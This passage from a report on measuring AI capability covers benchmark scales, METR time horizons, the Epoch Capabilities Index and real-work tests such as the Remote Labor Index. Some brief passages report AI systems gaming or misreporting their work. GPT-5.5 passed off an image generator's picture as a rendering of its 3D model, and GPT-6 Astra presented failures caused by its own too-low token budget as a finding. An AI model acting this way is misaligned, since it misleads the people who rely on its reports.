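Average accuracy rises from 82.4% with the best single models to 95.2% with the whole system. The single models therefore already achieved about 87% of the system's accuracy, and the benchmarks "missed" 12.8 percentage points. The size of the reduction in errors also depends on how one averages. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a 73% cut. The 82% figure is the average of the cuts on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to tests where the best model was already nearly perfect. On one set of Python problems, going from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction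 in errors.

The average cost for the 82% figure rises from $0.17 to $9.34, about 55 times as much, although the abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost. Fowler and colleagues believe a smarter procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, would cost much less.

They also give two smaller figures, which assume less help. If each model answers only once and the perfect judge picks from the 21 answers, errors fall by 66%. If the system has to choose one model before seeing any answers, but always picks the model most likely to get each question right, errors fall by 54%. The model that looks best on a question after ten tries may just have been lucky, so they corrected the 54% figure for this bias, which earlier studies had ignored.

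The results on GPQA Diamond show how much the judge contributes. The best model scores 94%, and the system with the perfect judge scores 100%, even with one answer per model. But each question is multiple-choice with four options, so if 21 people who knew no science each guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. The system would therefore score almost 100% even if the models knew nothing, because the judge would supply all the scientific knowledge.

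Terminal-Bench 2.0 supports the claim better, because automated tests can often check the work. Accuracy rises from 41% to 74%, and the cost per task rises from $2.61 to $122.89. Someone with good tests and enough money could get part of that gain in accuracy. How much depends on how often the tests accept bad work, which Fowler and colleagues leave for future research. They assume a perfect, free judge and say that real ones would reduce the gains, so their figures are best read as an upper limit on what better selection among these models could achieve.

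### How to set and report a budget

Testers avoid large compute budgets mainly because of the cost. Hugging Face says that one round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, costs about $40,000, and estimates that running everything eight times would cost $320,000. Academic groups and journalists often can't pay that. With the following procedure, testers spend money where it is most likely to change the conclusion.

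1. Write down whose budget the test should represent, starting from the earlier table of five questions. For a buyer, the limit is what the work is worth, or what a person would charge. For a misuser, it is what that person or state could plausibly spend.
2. Decide which answer counts before running anything. If users will see one answer, score the final one. Let the model retry or learn whether it was right only if the people in question have a checker, and use the checker they have.
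3. Try a small sample of tasks, including the longest, with a very generous limit. Use at least medium reasoning effort, and repeat each setting several times. Record the tokens used when each run first succeeded, and why each failed run ended.
4. Draw the curve and check whether it has levelled off. If the score is 62% at 5 million tokens and 65% at 10 million, it is still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase. Raise the limit if many runs were cut off. If the model was repeating itself, try separate attempts or a better scaffold first.
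5. Run the full test at the chosen limit. If money runs out, it is usually better to test fewer tasks properly than to starve all of them, but choose the tasks at random within each level of difficulty, so that the expensive ones don't disappear.
6. Add a cheap comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing any elaborate system against a plain call to the model and a single retry. This shows whether a gain came from the design or from the extra attempt.
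7. Count everything the model used, including failed runs and hidden reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) does this by adding up the input and output tokens of every call over a whole task.

The report should give the curve, the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. It should also give the number of attempts and submissions, any feedback the model received, the rule for choosing an answer, and the share of runs that hit a limit. For an invented model called Heron, a short version might read: "Heron repaired 65 of 100 programs at high effort. It had one attempt at each program, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt and no feedback from the hidden tests. We scored its final answer. The average cost was $14 at December 2026 prices. Twelve runs reached the token limit and the curve was still rising, so 65% is a minimum."

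## Choosing the scale for measuring progress

Heron, the invented model from earlier, repaired 65 of 100 programs. If its successor repairs 75, it is probably better at the job, but the extra ten points don't show how much better. The ten additional programs may have faults only slightly different from those Heron could already fix, or faults that no earlier model could fix. Percentages therefore don't show the size of an improvement, which we need to know to judge whether AI is improving quickly.

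### Why ten points have no fixed meaning

Suppose there are four kinds of task, each harder than the last. A model from 2024 solves only the first kind, its 2025 successor solves the first two, and the 2026 model solves the first three. Two benchmark makers each collect 100 tasks, but with different proportions of the four kinds.

| | Tasks of kinds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
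|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 20, 50, 10, 20 | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Benchmark B | 20, 10, 50, 20 | 20% | 30% | 80% |

Progress seems to slow sharply after 2025 on benchmark A but to accelerate on benchmark B. Both benchmarks test the same models and rank them in the same order, and neither benchmark's maker has made a mistake.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale has equal steps, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. But it has no true zero, so water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10. We need a scale with equal steps to say that AI progress is speeding up, and one that also has a true zero to say that one model is twice as capable as another.

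A percentage has both when it is used as a count of solved tasks. Problems arise when people use it to measure a broader ability, because they have to infer a skill from the score and then infer the ability from that skill. Both inferences can be imprecise and still preserve the order of the models. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but as Lewis points out, it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better.

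Some human abilities have a natural scale. A runner's 100-metre time is an almost direct measure of their speed, so halving the time means doubling the speed. Football scouts can time a player's sprint just as precisely, but footballing ability isn't proportional to speed. Lewis thinks AI capability is much more like football than sprinting.

The value of an extra point also depends on what people use the model for. An autopilot that makes the right correction 95% of the time is useless, because nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 5% of its attempts would already be enormously valuable. For uses like the autopilot, METR describes a scale that counts "nines" of reliability:

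−log₁₀(1 − p),

where p is the success rate. The result is 1 for a success rate of 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each step means a tenfold cut in failures. A rise from 40% to 45% adds only 0.04, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.30.

### Saturation

Percentages stop tracking progress once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for it to separate them. Suppose one model succeeds on 99% of tasks in the long run and another on 99.9%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the first fails about five and the second fails one or none. The second model fails a tenth as often, but a few faulty answer keys would be enough to hide the difference. A chart of the best scores also flattens near 100%, even if models are still improving quickly.

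Very hard tests also fail to show progress, because they can't distinguish between weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both score zero on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Tracking progress over a long period therefore requires either a series of tests or a scale with no lowest or highest score.

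### What correlated scores can show

The best reply to Lewis is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too, so the scores share a common signal. Averaging many tests should then cancel some of the quirks of each. Lewis accepts that this signal exists and compares it to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

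Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which tracked METR's time horizons more closely than single benchmarks typically did, even though they hadn't used the horizons to build it. The combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' horizons. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, although many of the single-benchmark comparisons involved few models.

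This is good evidence that the combined scale puts models in roughly the right order and that its largest gaps are real. It is much weaker evidence that one step is twice the size of another, because stretching part of a scale leaves the order unchanged and barely affects the correlation. Lewis replaced the values of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's updated version of this scale, with ranks, and the ranks correlated with the original values at about 0.97. But ranks are useless for measuring the speed of progress, because a company that released 100 small upgrades instead of one big one would raise the top rank by 100 places instead of one.

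Agreement between benchmarks can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Benchmark makers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time, and they often choose similar tasks, so twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

### Time horizon

Lacking a natural unit, METR grades tasks by how long they take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the working time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the expert.

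METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the rest it relies mainly on experts' estimates. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

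P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose the 50% horizon h is 8 hours and the slope β is 1. The curve predicts 89% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is 2 hours. With the same h but a β of 0.5, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

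The scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is true on average but has many exceptions. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people METR timed knew as little about each project as a new employee would. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers, who had experience with its code, were about ten times faster than the hired professionals on tasks taken from that code.

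The scale measures time, so it has equal steps and a true zero, but Lewis objects that hours aren't units of capability. The time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder, so a steady gain in ability lets a model complete tasks that take people two, then four, then eight times as long. On METR's suite, solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Progress that forms a straight line on a chart of tasks solved therefore forms an exponential on a chart of the horizon.

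Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI. That is a strong reason not to treat hours as units of intelligence, but it matters less to a manager who wants to know what length of task to delegate.

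#### How fragile the estimates are

To demonstrate an odd effect of the fitted curve, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real results, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to drop to 50%. The 80% horizon rose, as it should when results improve, and almost doubled to over two hours.

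The choice of tasks can matter even more. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning problems on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Most of the tasks it lists around that length are cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems, so a developer that trains a model on those skills can raise the model's horizon without making it much better at other software work.

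The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only 31 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

#### The state of the scale in late 2026

METR's task suite is too easy for the best models. Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to set an upper limit on its ability, but Opus 4.6 passed more than 80% of the suite. As a result, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an upper confidence limit of 60 hours, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

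METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. In October, the table in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* had no entry for any newer frontier model. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. These successes inflate the long end of the scale.

Testers can keep using such a scale if they restrict the models. AISI, for example, capped runs at 2.5 million tokens in a recent analysis because without the cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate horizons. Testers can still compare models under that budget, but the cap hides part of what the strongest ones can do. Time horizons remain informative for models well within the suite's range, but for frontier models they now provide little more than a lower bound on capability.

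### The cost of a fixed score

A saturated benchmark can still show how cheaply models reach a given score. The cost of a target score is the smallest spending x at which a model's score, s(x), reaches the target. When a user can check answers and retry, a simple version of this measure is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. In the earlier office example, this is $6 / 0.6 = $10 per completed task with Astra and $1.50 / 0.2 = $7.50 with Sol.

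*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast such costs fall. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks, then estimates how the price of a run changed over time at a constant score. The main results cover only models for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

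| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a constant score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The SWE-bench figure rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in prices. At the GPQA rate, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost about $190 in a year and $36 in two.

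Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one. A company that tracks only the cost of reaching a fixed score will conclude that AI is becoming very cheap, even though bills are rising for companies that always buy the best model.

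Some of the progress on GPQA-Diamond therefore came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, the yearly improvement among the best-value models fell by about half. The same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, so the reduction of about half is a rough estimate.

Measuring progress by the cost of reaching a fixed score is useful only while that score is worth reaching. A level that impressed people in 2024 may be of little interest in 2026, however cheap it has become. Prices also fall for reasons other than better technology, such as competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better methods, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Contamination could also distort this scale, since a small model that has memorised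 the answers reaches the target score very cheaply.

How fast the price falls depends on the target level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A claim that "AI gets ten times cheaper every year" therefore needs to specify the task and the level of performance.

### Expenditure horizon

The cost of a fixed score says nothing about whether a person could do the work for less. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares people and AI agents across a range of budgets. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people who have the same amount to spend. In symbols, it is

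sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)},

where s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x, s_H(x) is the human score, and "sup" means the upper limit of the budgets that meet the condition.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The table uses that rate for people and invented results for an agent that finds the easy improvements quickly and then gets stuck.

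| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| $20,000 | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $10,000, the budget above which people become the better choice. For $1,000, the agent achieves a 2% improvement that would cost $5,000 in human labour. This $4,000 saving is the largest in the table, so a sensible buyer might hand the work back to people long before spending reaches $10,000.

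This scale suits problems on which more money keeps producing better results. It requires a capability curve for people as well as for the agent, and the human curve is expensive to measure. If the two curves run almost parallel, a small error in either can greatly shift the point where they cross. If the agent outperforms people at every budget, the horizon has no finite value, and METR suggests comparing the costs of reaching the same score instead.

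The NanoGPT study also tested only agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that researchers normally use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to use the agent could get better results than either curve shows.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI is an attempt to put models from different years on one scale even though they took different tests. Google DeepMind funded the paper on which it is based, but Epoch AI runs the index independently, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* links a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark:

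score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))].

C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability increases, the expected score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 has a C − D of −10. Multiplying by the slope gives −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. A model at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. The ten points from 140 to 150 raise the expected score by 23 percentage points, while the ten from 150 to 160 raise it by only 15.

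The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty better, but it saturates sooner.

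#### Joining old and new tests

Models that took more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose there are three models, Wren, Robin and Finch, and two tests with slopes of 0.1. On the old test, Wren scores 50% and Robin 73%, which puts Robin 10 points above Wren. On the new test, Robin scores 27% and Finch 50%, which puts Finch 10 points above Robin. Finch is therefore 20 points above Wren, although the two never took the same test.

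This comparison depends on Robin. If Robin's developer had trained it towards the old test, the estimated leads of both Robin and Finch over Wren would be too large. The real index reduces this risk by using many links. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's position. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% interval with each value.

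*Included benchmarks* explains how Epoch AI adjusts scores before fitting the curves. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that pure guessing counts as zero, and it also allows for known errors in the benchmarks. The original version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest score a model could legitimately earn was 57%, and a raw score of 40% counts as about 70%.

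#### Why the index takes the highest score

Many models have several scores on one benchmark, from different effort settings or hosting companies. Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what each model can do. Low-effort tests would pull an average down. Epoch AI combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so an older version's scores don't count towards an updated one.

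Taking the highest score tends to overstate a model's performance. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five settings, and chance moves each measurement by about three points. The highest of the five will average about 63.5%. Testing a model in many settings therefore gives it a small advantage over one tested only once. The best setting may also differ between benchmarks, and the index doesn't include price or speed, so an ECI value doesn't describe what a user gets from any single setting.

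### Whether ten ECI points are always the same size

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the equation, this means that on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points always multiply the ratio of expected successes to failures by about 2.7.

Equal steps on this scale may not be equal steps in capability. Lewis objects that the spacing comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line between 0% and 100% would make the rise from 50% to 73% about one and a half times as large as the rise from 73% to 88%, while the S-shaped curve makes them equal. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted their data almost equally well, accounting for 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation, so we can't determine from the data which spacing is right.

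In practice, the choice of curve affects small gaps more than large ones, because most models have scores on several tests of different difficulty. Lewis agrees that a different curve wouldn't change the broad picture. But people often use the ECI to judge whether one release was a bigger advance than another, and the curve's assumed shape matters more for those comparisons.

Impressions of actual models don't settle the question either. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1, but many people had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, or that the data on early models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the scale's spacing was never reliable enough for this mismatch to need an explanation.

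### How the choice of benchmarks and reference models changes the index

The index measures whatever its component benchmarks have in common, so its values depend on which ones Epoch AI includes. For example, a model might code as well as a typical model that scores 160 on the index, but understand images only as well as one that scores 140. If all the tests are equally informative, this model will score about 150 when half of them test coding and half test image understanding, and about 155 when three quarters test coding.

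Splitting a benchmark has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that dividing one test into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight. FrontierMath, for example, is four of the index's benchmarks, because Epoch AI lists its hardest tier separately from the others and includes an old and a new version of each. If a model has scores on both versions, only the newer version's score counts, so no model has more than two FrontierMath scores in the index.

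The mix has also changed over time, and the index has grown from 41 components in mid-2026 to 59 now. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards, many of which test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. New tests may therefore have made the scale favour the strengths of new models, which matters for disputes about whether progress accelerated in 2024. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may just be better at separating the models that people now use.

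Ho and colleagues checked how much their estimate depends on particular benchmarks by repeatedly dropping some at random. Their main estimate of progress at the frontier was 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the repeated estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which large developers publish scores with the rest. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily be chance. These checks suggest that the overall result doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks, but they can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share.

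The ECI's components now include METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects. Because time horizons help determine the ECI, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than the agreement Ho and colleagues found.

#### The two reference models

The equation determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI has to choose the units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model in relation to them. If it had chosen 0 and 100 instead, a model that now scores 160 would score 150, but the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps would stay the same. A model at 165 therefore can't be called 10% more capable than one at 150.

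The reference models also affect how values change when new data arrive. Suppose new results increase the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%. Epoch AI still fits that distance into 20 points, so each point represents a larger step. A model at 160 drops to about 159, even if its estimated lead over GPT-5 hasn't changed. Comparisons of ECI values should therefore use a single version of the index.

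### What a single number hides

Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone who needs a model to write software could choose badly by looking only at the ECI.

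Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160, but is weaker elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general value despite being very capable in its own field. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks should therefore look at its cybersecurity results, even if its general value is modest.

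An overall score can fail to reflect the abilities a model lacks. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out image tests for models that can't process images. This is reasonable for comparing how well models reason about text, but it could mislead a buyer who needs to read scanned forms.

### Matching the scale to the claim

Lewis advises replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. For example, recorded incidents, newly found software flaws and insurance premiums can all help show whether AI has become a serious cybersecurity risk, as can test scores. For broad questions, Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, because money is at least the right unit for economic value. But they respond slowly, so they are little use as an early warning.

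Test scores are still the quickest evidence available, and each scale supports some claims better than others.

| Claim | Scale to use | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another at a skill | Percentage correct on an unsaturated benchmark | The margin of error, and examples of tasks that only one model solved |
| AI can do something new | A named task, with no scale at all | The finished work and how someone checked it |
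| Models can complete longer software tasks | Time horizon, up to about 16 hours | The 50% and 80% horizons with their intervals |
| A known ability is getting cheaper | Cost at a fixed score | The benchmark, the target score and the dates of the prices |
| An agent is better value than a person | Expenditure horizon | Both curves, and every cost they include |
| Models have improved across many tests | ECI | The interval, the version of the index and the results by field |

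Anyone making a claim about the shape of progress should also plot the scores on a second reasonable scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% in successive years. The yearly gain halves from 10 percentage points to 5, but progress is steady when measured by the failure rate, which halves each year from 20% to 10% to 5%. If progress slows on one scale but not on the other, we can't tell from the benchmark whether AI is slowing down.

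## Comparing scores with performance at real work

Most people who look up a model's score want to predict how well it will do real work, such as writing a usable report or drawing an accurate floor plan. Even a well-built scale doesn't help them if the score has little relationship to that work. To check for a relationship, testers have to give several models both the benchmark and the work, and see whether higher-scoring models also do the work better.

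### What would count as agreement

A buyer choosing between two products only needs to know that the model with the higher score usually produces better work. A manager deciding whether staff can stop checking a model's output also needs to know what share of that output is good enough to use.

Work tests are expensive, so testers usually test only a few models. Suppose six models show a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark score and quality of work. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or absent. With three models, the ranking by benchmark score will match the ranking by quality of work by chance one time in six.

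The models being compared aren't independent cases. Several may come from one developer, which reuses its data and methods, and newer models tend to be better at everything. A chart of models from 2024 to 2026 will therefore show a strong correlation between almost any two tests, much as children's shoe sizes correlate with their spelling ability because both increase with age.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. Models may be improving in some general ability, in which case the gains should carry over to untested work. Or companies may gather training data for each field separately and make sure that every release improves in many fields. High scores would then be weak evidence of ability at a job for which no company had gathered data. It is most informative to compare models of similar age and score, because a large difference in their work would show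 that the score misses something important.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known work test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses freelance projects. The team recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240 after checking. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

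The team left out work that requires physical presence, conversation with a client or a long wait for results. It also left out work that graders couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They are real commissions, but more self-contained than most, because everything the worker needs is in the project folder.

Trained graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned product. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which graders judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

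Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of sound grading than it seems, because almost every product failed in 2025. Two graders who each rejected 97% of products at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The best model now passes far more often, so the same level of agreement today would be much stronger evidence.

In October 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance alone moves a score of 41% by about six points either way, so it can't explain Claude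 Fable 5.2's lead.

Better test setups account for some of the rise since 2025. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. This is good elicitation for finding out what the best AI can do now, but the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

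These results rank the models in the same order as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at 169 in October, and the two are also about level on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 has a higher ECI and a higher automation rate. However, some agreement is expected because the Remote Labor Index is one of the ECI's components. The gaps also differ in size, since Fable 5.2 leads by a few ECI points but completed about twice as many projects acceptably.

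#### What the automation rate leaves out

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all the projects if clients use the cheapest acceptable worker for each:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H.

Here H is the professional's price for a project and A is the lowest price at which any tested AI completes it, or infinity if none does. Suppose a professional charges $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI completes the first two for $10 each. The automation rate is 67%, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $720, so autoflation is 28%.

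#### An automated judge that got the level wrong

Grading by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched that of human graders, at about 3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more projects than people did: 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

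One of GPT-5.5's projects helps to explain the error. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, and operating such software is among the tasks AI agents still do worst.

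### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to automate the jobs of its staff. In early 2026, one of its researchers gave models several of his tasks. The models failed all of them by the standard in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which counts a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice.

In October, the test grew to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the percentage of the requirements for a human employee that the work met, so 100%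 would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

A second round, again graded by people, tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

| Model and month of test | ECI | Requirements met on Epoch AI's tasks |
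|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | about level with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | about level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

OpenAI's newer model has a higher ECI than its predecessor but did no better on Epoch AI's tasks, while Anthropic's newer model improved on both. Comparisons like this matter most because the models are about the same age and have similar scores, but this test has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average gap of 17 has a margin of error of about 13, so Fable 5.2 is probably better at this work, but its lead could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Comparing results from different months also assumes that the tasks and the grading stayed the same.

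In research tasks, the models made the mistakes of a careless junior researcher. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it risky to let them grade themselves. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

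A model that meets 82% of the requirements can also produce work that's ready to use much less than 82% of the time. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements to be ready to use, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in only 14% of its reports. To meet all ten in 82% of them, it would have to meet each requirement about 98% of the time.

Two Claude models reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Hong and colleagues removed another task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but the average then understates how much of Epoch AI's work AI can already do.

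### GDPval and the work tests that disagree with one another

OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, made AI look close to professional standard. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their typical work into tasks. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

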